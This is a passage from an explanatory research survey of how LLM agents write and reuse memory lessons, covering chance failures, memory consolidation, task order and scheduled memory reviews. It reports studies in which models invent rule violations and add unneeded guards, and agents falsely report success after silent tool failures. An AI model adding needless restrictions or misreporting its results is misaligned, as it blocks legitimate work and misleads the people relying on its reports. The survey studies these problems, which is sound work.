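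As with Baron and Hershey's students, the principle alone was not always enough. With the note in its instructions, Mistral Large 4 still wrote a lesson that recommended switching tools after an error, "even if the first tool has higher historical reliability". The reader followed it, although the log again stated that failures were independent.

It is unclear why the single instruction worked, because it changed several things at once. It removed the demand to explain and prevent a failure, removed the preference for recovery procedures, and added permission to change nothing. Testing the original pair of instructions with that permission, and the single instruction without it, would show which change helped.

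Nakayashiki suspects that the failure instruction itself causes some of the harm, because it presupposes that something about the run was at fault. The improvement under the single instruction fits this explanation but does not prove it. Still, a developer whose agent writes lessons could reasonably start by giving it the option to write none.

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a system that combines similar ideas in its instruction to the model. After each run, whatever the overall result, the model may write up to two lessons about effective behaviour and up to two about mistakes, or none at all. It must not treat a sound action as a mistake merely because the response was unhelpful, or a poor action as effective merely because the response was useful.

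The system improved an agent's results. With GPT-5.5, the agent answered 68.1% of 720 tasks correctly without memory, 71.0% with failure lessons, 72.2% with success lessons and 73.2% with both. The differences between the three kinds of memory could be due to chance, but the agent did better with any of them than with no memory. Failure lessons helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, and success lessons helped it finish in fewer steps.

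These gains don't show that the rule about luck works, because the experiment had no version without that rule. The simulated tools also never failed at random. A call returned an error only if the agent had chosen a tool or details that differed from the reference solution. Nearly every failure therefore contained useful information, and the agent was right to react to it.

### Failures that were not luck

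A model can also misread a failure that has a real cause. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learned only from tasks they had failed. The same model had already failed each selected task three times in preliminary attempts, so bad luck is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

They then reviewed by hand how the agents turned these failures into lessons. When Qwen3.5-27B used ReasoningBank, it missed the relevant cause or gave an unsupported one in 46.5% of reviewed updates on household tasks and 53.2% on customer-service tasks. About three in ten updates dropped a condition or stated a guess as a certainty. In one case, advice to go back before starting a new search became advice to always go back from a results page. The reader of Qwen's backup lesson similarly ignored a condition.

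The setting was harder than Nakayashiki's in that nobody told the agents their attempts had failed, so some misreadings began when the model mistook a failure for a success. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, did better with a different learning method, but still got the cause wrong in 31% of reviewed updates on household tasks and 39% of those on customer service.

The lessons often helped when an agent retried the task they came from, but rarely on new tasks. Zhao and colleagues then kept only the lessons they had verified as correct. Retries improved slightly, but in four of five configurations the agents did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. A correct account of one failure may be too specific to help on other tasks. Lessons from successful runs transferred better, perhaps because they showed a complete sequence of steps that worked.

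Even a correct explanation of tonight's error may therefore be of little use to the export agent beyond that error. A lesson about checking whether the file arrived could help on many nights, whereas one about which tool to use is a less accurate version of what the log already shows.

### When a tool really has changed

All the failures in Nakayashiki's experiment were temporary and uninformative, so the two changed instructions could not do harm. If the better tool had really broken, permission to change nothing might have led the model to leave out a lesson that the next run needed. A fair test would mix chance failures with real breakdowns and measure how often the model writes a false lesson and how often it leaves out a needed one.

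*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes a test that could check whether agents still respond to real changes in reliability. It gives an agent groups of tools that do the same job, then changes which group is reliable without telling the agent. An instruction that makes agents ignore chance failures should not stop them from switching groups in this test.

Random failures are harder to handle when tools can also change. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents must work out which tool does what, while some calls time out at random. Claude Sonnet 5 eventually retried 78.7% of the calls that had timed out. GPT-5.4 retried 58.6%, but only 43.6% when the tools' functions could also change, since a failure could then come from either a random timeout or a changed function.

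Under those conditions, stored memory raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of eventual retries from 59.8% to 75.6%, apparently because the agent had a record of what each tool did. Memory can therefore help an agent as well as mislead it. A record of facts about the tools may be safer than advice drawn from one failure, though no experiment has yet compared the two directly.

Agents can also trust their memory too much. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a simple calendar, task list or mail program, then changed one detail of the program without announcing it. One change renamed the calendar's participant field from "attendees" to "guests". Agents that had used the old version often kept writing "attendees", even though the tool's current definition listed the new name. The calendar accepted the request and saved the event without participants.

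When the documentation did not explain what a value meant, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with valid experience in all of them, and agents with out-of-date experience in 23%. The agents with out-of-date experience usually reported success because the program had returned no error, so they had no sign that they needed to change their approach.

Xu and colleagues also found that the results depended on who wrote the history. When researchers wrote it and included a step that checked the result, agents copied the check and avoided most of the harm. Nakayashiki's previous runs were also scripted, so lessons from an agent's real runs might have a larger or smaller effect than 0.112.

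Announcing the update barely helped Xu and colleagues' agents. Telling them to read the documentation worked only if the instruction came with the request and the documentation contained the answer. Checking the saved result after each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

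## Agents that save a lesson after every task

Nakayashiki showed each lesson to one reader for one choice. An agent that saves a lesson after every task may read the same lesson hundreds of times. It also writes new lessons from runs that the old ones influenced, so an early mistake can carry over into later lessons.

### What goes into memory

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) built an agent that saves lessons only from web tasks that a language model judges successful. After each such task, the model extracts short routines called workflows and replaces details such as "dry cat food" with placeholders. For example, the agent learned to find a place by name on a map website, then built on that workflow to look up the place's zip code.

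"Agent Workflow Memory" tested its agent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites such as an online shop, a forum and a map. With GPT-4, the agent completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 15.0% for an agent without workflows that received web pages in the same format. On a smaller set without near-duplicate tasks, the rates were 33.2% and 20.5%, so the workflows helped with more than repeats of earlier tasks.

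Agent Workflow Memory saves workflows only from successes and puts all of them into the agent's context, so a bad workflow can affect every later task. ReasoningBank saves lessons from failures too, and it shows the agent only the lessons from the most similar past task. A bad lesson therefore reaches fewer tasks, but it can come from an unlucky failure as well as a lucky success.

### Why early luck lasts

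Ye and colleagues ran a GPT-5-mini agent without memory three times on WebArena. It solved 43.3% of the tasks in all three runs and 65.4% in at least one. On the 22% it solved only once or twice, luck would have affected what either method saved.

In a simple model, the effects of such luck can last a long time. Suppose two strategies work equally well and the memory starts with one entry for each. The agent picks an entry at random, follows it, and adds another entry for the same strategy if it succeeds. The first success raises that strategy's share of the memory from 1/2 to 2/3, but the hundredth changes the shares by less than one percentage point. After 100 successes, every possible split is equally likely, a standard result for this model, which is known as Pólya's urn. In about one run in five, one of the two equally good strategies holds more than 90% of the entries. If one strategy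 works more often than the other, its share eventually approaches 100%, but slowly.

In WebArena's map tasks, the map website sometimes failed to show a route, so the agent estimated the driving distance from the straight-line distance, which it calculated with the haversine formula. In one task, it had to say whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a local university within an hour. The straight-line distance was about 22 km, so "yes" was a safe answer, and the benchmark marked it correct. The agent then saved a lesson in which it called the method a "robust routing fallback".

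The estimate was reasonable for a yes-or-no question with such a wide margin, but a task that asks for the exact driving time needs the website's route. Chance largely determined when the agent saved the formula to memory, and the earlier it did, the more often it used the formula in later tasks.

### Repeating the tests

Ye and colleagues then tested both memory methods, using GPT-5-mini both as the agent and to write the lessons. Besides WebArena, they used VisualWebArena, whose 910 tasks also require the agent to understand images. They also used 267 tasks from SCUBA, a test on customer-management software. They ran each setting three times, while earlier work had usually reported only one run. Repeated runs are affordable, since one pass through WebArena cost about $25.

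The three benchmarks cover 12 domains, which gives 24 comparisons for the two methods. The standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of them, fell in five and stayed the same in two. On the tasks for GitLab, a code-hosting site, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

But three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. Even if memory had no effect on the true spread, the measured standard deviation would rise by more than half in about 31% of such comparisons, or about seven of the 24. It rose that much in 11. The comparisons also aren't independent, because both methods share the same baseline runs. With two other models, ReasoningBank increased the spread in 7 of 12 and 5 of 12 comparisons. Memory may amplify luck, but the evidence for a general effect is weak. The evidence that single runs are unreliable is much stronger,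 since large gaps between runs appeared with every model.

ReasoningBank raised the average success rate on WebArena from 54.8% to 56.3%. The p-value for this 1.5-point gain was 0.23, so a difference at least this large would appear 23% of the time if memory had no effect. After three more runs of each setup, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07, so a small real benefit is quite possible. Agent Workflow Memory lowered the average by 0.7 points.

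The effect also varied between domains, which the averages don't show. Over six runs, ReasoningBank raised the success rate on shopping tasks from 45.8% to 51.1% but lowered it on tasks that involve several websites from 34.0% to 28.1%.

The gains may be smaller partly because newer agents have less to learn. On the 684 tasks in the original ReasoningBank test, GPT-5-mini without memory succeeded 55.3% of the time, slightly more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with ReasoningBank. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Ye and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, memory added 2.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the original test. The software around the model and the set of tasks also differed, though.

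### The easy tasks came first

All of these gains came from runs in which the agent did the tasks in their numbered order. Without memory, the agent solved about 75% of the first WebArena tasks but fewer than 40% after about task 150. The people who wrote the benchmark may have started with easier tasks. An agent with memory could therefore collect sound workflows before it reached the harder tasks.

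Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks in two different ways and repeated the tests:

| Model, benchmark and method | No memory | Numbered order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, WebArena, workflows | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |
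| GPT-5-mini, VisualWebArena, workflows | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, WebArena, ReasoningBank | 40.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, WebArena, ReasoningBank | 49.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% | not tested |

With GPT-5-mini on WebArena, ReasoningBank averaged about 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Agent Workflow Memory did slightly worse, even though it never saves lessons from failures, so misleading failure lessons cannot explain the whole drop. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank kept its small gain in both shuffled orders.

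Ye and colleagues report results for the agent without memory only with the tasks in numbered order, so the comparison assumes that task order doesn't affect that agent. This should hold if every task starts with the websites in their original state.

*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) also finds that task order matters. On AlfWorld, the household tasks from the Reflexion experiments, task order contributed a standard deviation of 1.8 points and randomness in the model's answers contributed 1.1. Order therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the combined variance, though these figures come from only five repetitions.

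*LifeMem* (2026) compares ways of ordering an agent's tasks. With GPT-4o mini, its memory system scored 44.1 when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.6 when tasks came in random order. Collecting five transcripts of the same type before updating the memory from all of them at once raised the random-order score to 41.6. A deployed agent could do the same, since this doesn't require control over which requests arrive. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) arranges its tasks from easy to hard. Good results there would show that an agent can learn from a planned sequence, but users don't send their requests in that order.

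### Missing information about the task

Ye and colleagues found that many lessons were useless or harmful even though the lesson writer received the benchmark's own score instead of a model's verdict, which could have been wrong.

Some lessons called for fetching data through an API (a way for programs to exchange data directly), but the agent could only use a browser. The lesson writer had not been told about this limit. Other lessons called for asking the user for confirmation, which was impossible in the test, so an agent that followed them could wait until its time ran out.

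One task was to show the user something for teeth grinding. To pass, the agent had to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but it gave general medical information and suggested seeing a dentist. After the task was marked a failure, the agent wrote a lesson about asking for a patient's symptoms and medical history before giving advice. This lesson does not help an agent find products, though it might be good advice for a medical assistant.

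The benchmark's score was not always right either. In another task, the agent correctly reported spending of $0.00, but the scoring program rejected the answer because it did not match the expected "0". The agent then saved a lesson about looking for purchases under other accounts. A more careful reading of its transcript could not have revealed why the answer was rejected.

To supply some of the missing information, Ye and colleagues gave the lesson writer the scoring criteria and reports of whether each click or text entry had worked. They also changed its instructions to exclude APIs and requests for confirmation. Together, these changes raised ReasoningBank's success rate by 2.9 points in the first shuffled order and 1.1 in the second, but the agent still did worse in both orders than it did without memory.

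They report that the two gains recover 31% of the drop, which is roughly right if the drop is measured from ReasoningBank's score in the numbered order. If it is measured from the score of the agent without memory, the gains recover about 44%. Either way, more than half of the drop remains unexplained. An agent at work may also never receive the scoring criteria.

### A wrong diagnosis, repeated

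An agent can also have all the necessary information and still misread a failure. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) uses the term "memory confabulation" for cases where an agent stores a false account of its task and keeps acting on it. The paper examines public logs of Reflexion's retry loop, in which GPT-3.5, an old model, attempted 134 AlfWorld tasks up to 15 times each.

To find memories that had stopped changing, they calculated a "reflection repetition rate":

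RRR = (later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections − 1)

Two reflections count as near copies if their text is at least 85% similar by a standard measure. A task's repetition rate is the share of its reflections, after the first, that nearly copy an earlier one. For example, a task with five reflections, three of them near copies of earlier ones, has a rate of 0.75. Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 had a rate of 0.5 or more. Those 16 tasks took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the other 34.

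None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the object the agent had to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though every attempt began by restating the correct task.

Zero out of 121 is so low that the data need checking. Dixit and colleagues identified the correct objects from the names of the game files, so a mismatch between those names and the logs could also produce a zero. Comparing the names with the task descriptions in the transcripts would show whether they match.

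Slow progress might also have caused the repetition instead of resulting from it. To test this, Dixit and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks with an empty memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, when it had needed seven and eight attempts with reflections. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts allowed, and the researchers concluded that those tasks were too hard for the model with or without memory.

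That conclusion is doubtful. The paper's results list the original runs as taking 2 to 14 attempts to solve tasks, yet count none of the 16 tasks as solved. If the listed attempts are right, the agent with the supposedly false memories solved ten of the 14 "too hard" tasks within ten attempts, and its memory may have helped. A change in the model or software between the two sets of runs could also explain the difference. Only two tasks therefore remain as evidence that false reflections caused harm.

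Dixit and colleagues next tried to keep the model from inventing its own explanation. A simple program searched each transcript for actions that had no effect and actions the agent kept repeating. It listed these in the reflection prompt, along with the task, and the model had to explain those failures.

| GPT-3.5 on the 16 tasks | Ordinary reflections | Failures extracted by program |
|---|---|---|
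| Reflections naming the correct object | 0 of 121 | 134 of 156 |
| Average repetition rate | 0.64 | 0.10 |

With this method, the agent solved three of the 16 tasks, only one more than with no memory. The reflections may have improved partly because the new prompt repeated the task and told the model to name exact objects. When Dixit and colleagues used the newer GPT-4o mini with ordinary reflections, all 142 reflections named the correct object, but the agent still solved only two tasks.

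More specific feedback may prevent some of this repetition. Only 4 of 23 memories were stuck in programming problems, where a failed test shows exactly which case went wrong, compared with 55 of 67 in an online shopping test that reported only success or failure. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't prove that feedback made the difference. Still, the export agent could easily save the exact error message and the call that caused it before asking a model for an explanation.

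### Telling the causes apart

If the export agent succeeds less often after a month of saving lessons, the cause could be bad luck, wrong diagnoses or missing information. All three can produce the same drop, but they need different remedies.

Repeating a failed run several times without the new lesson helps to identify bad luck. If the unchanged agent sometimes succeeds, the failure was at least partly due to chance. If it always fails, the agent's explanation for the failure may still be wrong, and the transcript may contain evidence against that explanation, such as an error message about a missing file. If there is no fault in the transcript, the agent may lack a fact that only someone else can supply, such as the file format the accountant needs. More runs would then only let the agent guess again.

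A lesson can also be correct when written but wrong for the next task. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which the left and right controls were reversed between levels. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the old direction into the next level and failed at first. In two runs, it then rewrote its program to make the direction a setting it could choose each time. When the controls reversed again, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, it replaced one fixed direction with the other, so it made the same mistake when the controls reversed again.

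### When saved lessons help

Memory works better when the agent saves only correct runs. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared four rules for choosing which runs an agent saves as examples for later tasks. Most of the tests used GPT-4o mini. In the table, the fixed memory never grows, and the last rule saves a run only if it matches the correct answer.

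| Task | Fixed memory | Save every run | Save if a model approves | Save if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about medical records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Planning a car's path | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Identifying network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than adding nothing, because the agents closely copied old runs on similar tasks, including their mistakes. A correctness check helps only where someone can supply the right answer, and it isn't always enough. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Agent Workflow Memory saved only runs that the benchmark marked correct, and it still did worse than an agent with no memory when the tasks were shuffled.

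In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) provide some of the strongest evidence that even imperfect lessons can be useful. They let agents practise on one set of tasks over ten rounds, then tested them on different tasks without changing their memory further. Across three models and three benchmarks, agents with stored lessons succeeded 49.0% of the time on average, compared with 40.6% for agents without memory, and did better in all nine combinations. Discarding lessons after use worked even better in the four combinations where the researchers tested it.

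The effect of memory also depends on the model. In the same experiments, an older method that turns past runs into general rules raised one model's success rate on AlfWorld from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered another's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

Drawing a lesson from several attempts can reduce the influence of luck. In one version of ReasoningBank, Ouyang and colleagues had an agent attempt each shopping task five times and compare the attempts before writing lessons. The success rate of a single attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. The difference is only six tasks out of 187, so it could be chance. The approach still makes sense, because when the same decision succeeds three times and fails twice, it is harder for the agent to blame that decision for every failure.

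In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) had a model read three or five runs on different tasks and then rewrite the agent's instructions. They tested each new version on the same validation tasks. Over ten rounds with three runs per batch, the best instructions raised success on one kind of AlfWorld task from 13.3% to 42.4%, even though the model had no special training. Choosing the best of ten versions by their validation scores exaggerates the gain, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a 29-point difference.

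How an agent chooses which saved lessons to use also matters. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks lessons by their relevance and by how well earlier runs that used them went, with a bonus for lessons the agent has rarely tried. The bonus gives a good lesson another chance after an unlucky first use, much as extra tries protect against the hot stove effect. The agents improved substantially, but the researchers also trained the model's weights, so the ranking may explain only part of the improvement.

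*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that coding agents benefited more from larger collections of memories and from collections that covered more kinds of task. It also reports that some memories led agents to treat an inadequate check as proof of success.

With current models, saved lessons may help mainly at the start of a task. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), agents carried notes from one research task on energy systems to the next. The notes recorded evidence, confidence and when the advice might fail. Matching notes improved the starting results over shuffled notes by 2.6 points for Claude Opus 5, 5.9 for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the end of the task, the difference was small for the first two models, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with the matching notes than with the shuffled ones.

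## Scheduled reviews of past sessions

An agent that saves a lesson after every task has to interpret each result before it sees the next. A scheduled review could show that a server error was the 37th failure in 301 runs, but only if the reviewer reads comparable runs and counts the failures.

### How dreaming works

In May 2026, Anthropic launched dreaming, a feature of Claude Managed Agents, its service for running other companies' agents. The feature is a research preview, and developers have to request access. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reads a memory store and past sessions, looks for patterns and revises the memory. The patterns include "recurring mistakes" and methods that several agents have arrived at separately. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasts dreaming with compaction, in which a model condenses one long conversation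 so that it can continue.

The review produces a reorganised version of the memory. It merges duplicate notes and, according to the company blog Inventive HQ, resolves contradictions in favour of the most recent information. The developer decides whether the new version takes effect automatically or only after a person has looked at the changes.

Preferring recent information makes sense for facts that change, such as a server's address, but it could do harm with success rates. Suppose the export agent's memory describes the better tool as reliable, and last night's transcript shows it failing. Both can be true, because a tool that works 88% of the time fails the other 12%. A reviewer that treated them as a contradiction would replace a conclusion from 300 runs with one from a single night.

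The main result in the launch announcement came from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. Its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in its own tests. Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate or the number of tasks, so the rise could have been, for example, from 2% to 12%. The agents had remembered quirks of particular tools and workarounds for certain file types. Such facts hold every time, so the gain shows little about how dreaming handles outcomes that depend on luck.

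### A wrong note about a map

Anthropic published more detailed experiments in November in *The components of agent memory* (2026). One of them used the video game Pokémon Red, as described in 机器之心's Chinese account of the work, *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). Claude had to cross a mountain through a cave with an entrance in the west and an exit in the east. Players can drop off a ledge near the entrance but can't climb back up, and the drop leads back to the road they came from.

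Claude used a building near the entrance as a landmark but wrongly noted that it stood east of the mountain. When Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain and recorded the crossing as done. A few steps later it dropped off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude concluded that it had walked too far west.

Anthropic then ran dreaming on the memory folder that contained the mistake. Claude compared the notes with the transcript, found the error and corrected them. With the corrected notes, Claude walked back to the mountain and reached the next city. With the uncorrected notes, it ended up on the earlier road three times, retreated to the previous city and had not crossed the mountain when the run ended.

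机器之心 describes only one continuation from each version of the notes, so luck may have affected how far each one got. Luck hardly matters for the correction itself, because the transcript showed where the building was and the map never changes. One transcript was therefore enough to justify rewriting the note, but one transcript of the export agent's failed run isn't enough to settle which tool is better.

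### What models choose to record

A review can only correct notes that the agent has written. Anthropic studied note-writing with a test in which Claude queries a database to answer a series of questions. After each answer, Claude learns the correct one and can write a note for later. Every question starts a new session, so only the notes carry over.

With memory, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.655 to 0.838 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833, according to Park (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, a Korean account of the experiments. The notes varied greatly between models. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 put its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle of forming a guess, testing it and storing a rule, and most of its entries included evidence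 that the rule was right.

When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of what they had gained from memory. This is likely because a correct answer also shows that a method works, and the model can reuse that method on later questions. Sonnet 4.6 often didn't open its memory, and telling it to read its memory first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score.

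In Pokémon Red, the stronger model, Claude Fable 5, also kept far fewer notes than Sonnet 3.7. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one of the badges that mark progress. It had recorded every battle and item, and these records soon went out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move. Fable 5 kept nine files in two folders, plus one summary file, and had earned four badges. It left out anything the screen would show anyway.

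Anthropic's account makes one of Fable 5's notes seem more impressive than it is. The model had thrown seven balls at a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, without success. It changed the rhythm of its button presses, caught the creature on the next throw, and recorded a rule to change the rhythm after three failures in a row. But catching depends partly on chance. If each ball works one time in three regardless of rhythm, seven failures in a row happen about 6% of the time, and the eighth ball still has a one-in-three chance. The new rhythm might have fixed a real problem with the controls. A fair test would alternate the two rhythms over a few dozen throws.

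Anthropic also had Claude use dreaming to build a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 files belonging to a software company. With only the wiki, Claude's answers to 25 questions met 13% of the grading criteria after two dreaming sessions and 48% after 128. Its answers met 53% with search alone and 61% with both search and the wiki. The wiki didn't always help. For one legal task, Claude wrote 68 pages about ten documents, making the wiki 1.77 times as large as its sources.

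None of these experiments shows whether dreaming can distinguish bad luck from a bad decision. The database test supplied correct answers, the mountain's location was fixed, and the wiki consisted of document summaries. The Magikarp note came from a noisy outcome, but Anthropic didn't test whether its rule worked. Answering the question would require an experiment like Nakayashiki's in which the same decisions succeed or fail by chance and a dreaming process reads a whole batch of the outcomes.

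### When many sessions average out luck

In principle, luck should be much less likely to mislead a review of many sessions than a lesson drawn from a single session. An export agent that uses a tool once a night needs ten months to collect 300 runs, while 100 agents with the same job collect them in three nights. A review could compare the tools on those runs before changing any agent's instructions.

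The 300 runs may contain much less information than their number suggests, though. If a server fails for an hour, dozens of agents fail for the same reason. When any two of the n runs on one night have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 100 runs a night and a correlation of 0.2, each night counts for 4.8 runs and all three nights for about 14. More nights would help far more than more agents.

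Most reviews will also cover many tasks. Suppose a batch of 100 transcripts contains five runs of each of 20 tools, all of which work 88% of the time. Each tool has an 11% chance of failing at least twice. On average, about two of the 20 will do so, and there is a 91% chance that at least one will. A reviewer looking for recurring mistakes would therefore usually find what look like recurring mistakes, even if all the tools were equally good and no agent had done anything wrong.

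A memory that doesn't keep its counts causes a different problem. Agents that have learned which tool is better will use it more often, so it will also produce more of the failures. Say they used the better tool in 280 runs and its rival in 20. At their usual failure rates of 12% and 40%, the better tool would fail about 34 times and the rival 8 times. Someone who read only the failures would find about four times as many for the better tool, although its failure rate is lower. This would make an instruction to record only failures especially harmful here, and Anthropic's database test couldn't reveal this effect.

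Counts can also disappear when several agents write to the same file. In one of Anthropic's legal tests, agents writing to a shared table of contract terms overwrote one another's entries, and the resulting brief covered only 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for. Coverage improved after Claude revised the instructions so that a single agent wrote a separate page for each contract. A tally of successes and failures would be safer in an ordinary database, where a program can add them up.

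A mistake in a scheduled review can affect more work than a mistake in one agent's notes. Dreaming may move a note to the top of the memory, which loads at the start of every session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, automatic memory loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main file, but a wrong rule in that part still loads in every session.

### Finding a failure that never happened

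Even a batch with no failures can mislead a reviewer. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on records of a simple board game in which every move was legal and labelled as legal. A model read a set of twelve games and could switch on any of four guards, pieces of code that check or change what an agent does. One guard repaired badly written moves, one only added comments, one blocked moves off the board, and one blocked a "special-rule violation", which in the underlying code meant an illegal castling move.

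The program that generated the moves could not produce castling, so nothing in these games could break that rule. The right response was to switch on no guard. Five models each reviewed four sets of games three times, which made 60 runs for every version of the test:

| What the games contained | Runs that switched on the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| An illegal castling move, added by hand | 60 of 60 |
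| Only legal moves, with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with a square that happened to recur | 15 of 60 |

In the 15 runs, the models justified the guard by citing violations that hadn't occurred. One explanation mentioned "repeated moves to the same position". Some real board games, such as chess, have rules about repetition, but this game had no rule against it.

Wang and colleagues then changed one condition at a time and found that a single review produced the false violation only when three conditions held together. The pattern had to resemble a familiar rule. When they planted a repeated square on purpose, the models switched on the guard in 13 of 60 runs, but patterns such as moves along one diagonal or into the corners had no effect in 180 runs. The models also had to be unsure whether they knew all the rules. One added sentence, which stated that the labels were authoritative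 and the rules complete, reduced the 15 cases to none. Finally, the instructions had to presuppose failures. The original wording told the model that it would see "failing games" and should remove the failures. With neutral wording, the guard again stayed off in all 60 runs. (Zero in 60 still allows for a true rate of up to 6%.)

The average of 25% is a poor guide to models in general because most of it comes from one model. GLM-5.1 switched on the guard in 11 of its 12 runs, while the other four models did so in 4 of 48 runs combined. Wang and colleagues later added three models. One made the mistake in 2 of 12 runs, and the others never did. The experiment therefore shows that the mistake can happen and what prevents it, but not how common it is. It also covers only one small game.

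The result still strengthens Nakayashiki's suspicion about ReasoningBank's failure instruction. In that experiment there was a failure to explain, but here some models invented one because the wording presupposed it. A neutral question about what happened is therefore safer for a scheduled review than a request for a list of mistakes.

### Why the invented fix stays

Wang and colleagues also let the models revise a set of guards over four rounds. The loop accepted any addition that didn't lower the share of games without a failure, and it never removed anything. Where no failures occur, that share is 100% from the start. The invented guard blocks no legal move, so the share stays at 100%, the loop accepts the guard, and no later score can provide evidence against it.

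The guard was present in 1 of 60 series after the first round and in 8, 10 and 11 after the next three. The instructions no longer mentioned failures and every prompt reported the perfect score, so being asked to add guards seems to have been enough encouragement. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had never invented a violation in a single review, did so in 5 of 12 series. GLM-5.1 also did so in 5, fewer than before.

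A stricter loop, which accepted only changes that raised the score, rejected the guard when a model proposed it alone. But in games with real failures, the guard got through in 2 of 60 series, bundled with useful fixes. A rule requiring evidence worked better. The model had to cite a game with a real failure, and a program had to confirm that the guard would have prevented it. Under this rule, the loop never accepted the invented guard and still adopted both real fixes in all 60 series.

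Letting the loop delete guards also helps, but less reliably, because deleting a useless guard doesn't change the score either. Whether the guard is removed then depends largely on the model's tendency to delete what isn't needed. When Wang and colleagues simply had the models look at the guards again, the models removed the invented one 88% of the time.

A useless guard only took up space in this game, but in a working agent it could slow every run or block an action that someone needs. The evidence rule could also accept a bad lesson from the export agent. The agent could cite a real failure of the better tool, and a program could confirm that avoiding the tool would have prevented that failure. The rule would accept the lesson because it tests whether a failure happened, not whether the agent should have chosen differently.

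### Damage from rewriting the memory

Even when a review judges every session correctly, writing down its conclusions can make the memory worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied consolidation, in which a model turns records of individual tasks into a smaller set of general lessons. They used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, which require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these without memory. It was then given the correct solutions to the same 19 puzzles and built a memory from them, revising it after each one. By the tenth round, it solved only about 54% of them.

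Zhang and colleagues' results show that GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54% of the puzzles, so it failed on about 46%. Their abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the failure rate, and is the source of the widely repeated claim.

Even 46% probably overstates the damage. Zhang and colleagues chose the 19 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them all, and if some of those successes were lucky, a second attempt would go worse with or without a memory. Their larger test reduces this problem by using 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory, and taking its average over those attempts, 58.5%, as the baseline. The average fell to 55.1% after one round of updates, a difference that could be chance, and to 38.5% after ten rounds. That 20-point drop from the baseline is more than eight times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance.

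Because the model had the correct solutions, the experiment isolates the harm from rewriting and doesn't test how a memory copes with noisy outcomes. When GPT-5.4 consolidated the whole set in one pass instead of after each puzzle, its success rate on the 19 puzzles stayed at 100%. This favours scheduled reviews, provided they return to the original records each time. A nightly job that revises the previous night's summary is closer to the version that failed.

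To find out which part of the process caused the loss, Zhang and colleagues took away parts of it and measured GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 updates:

| What the model could do with its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
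| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Hiding the old lessons raised accuracy by 20 points when the model could only add new ones. This suggests that mistakes in early lessons had shaped the later ones. The remaining gap of nearly seven points shows that the model was already losing information the first time it turned a record into a lesson.

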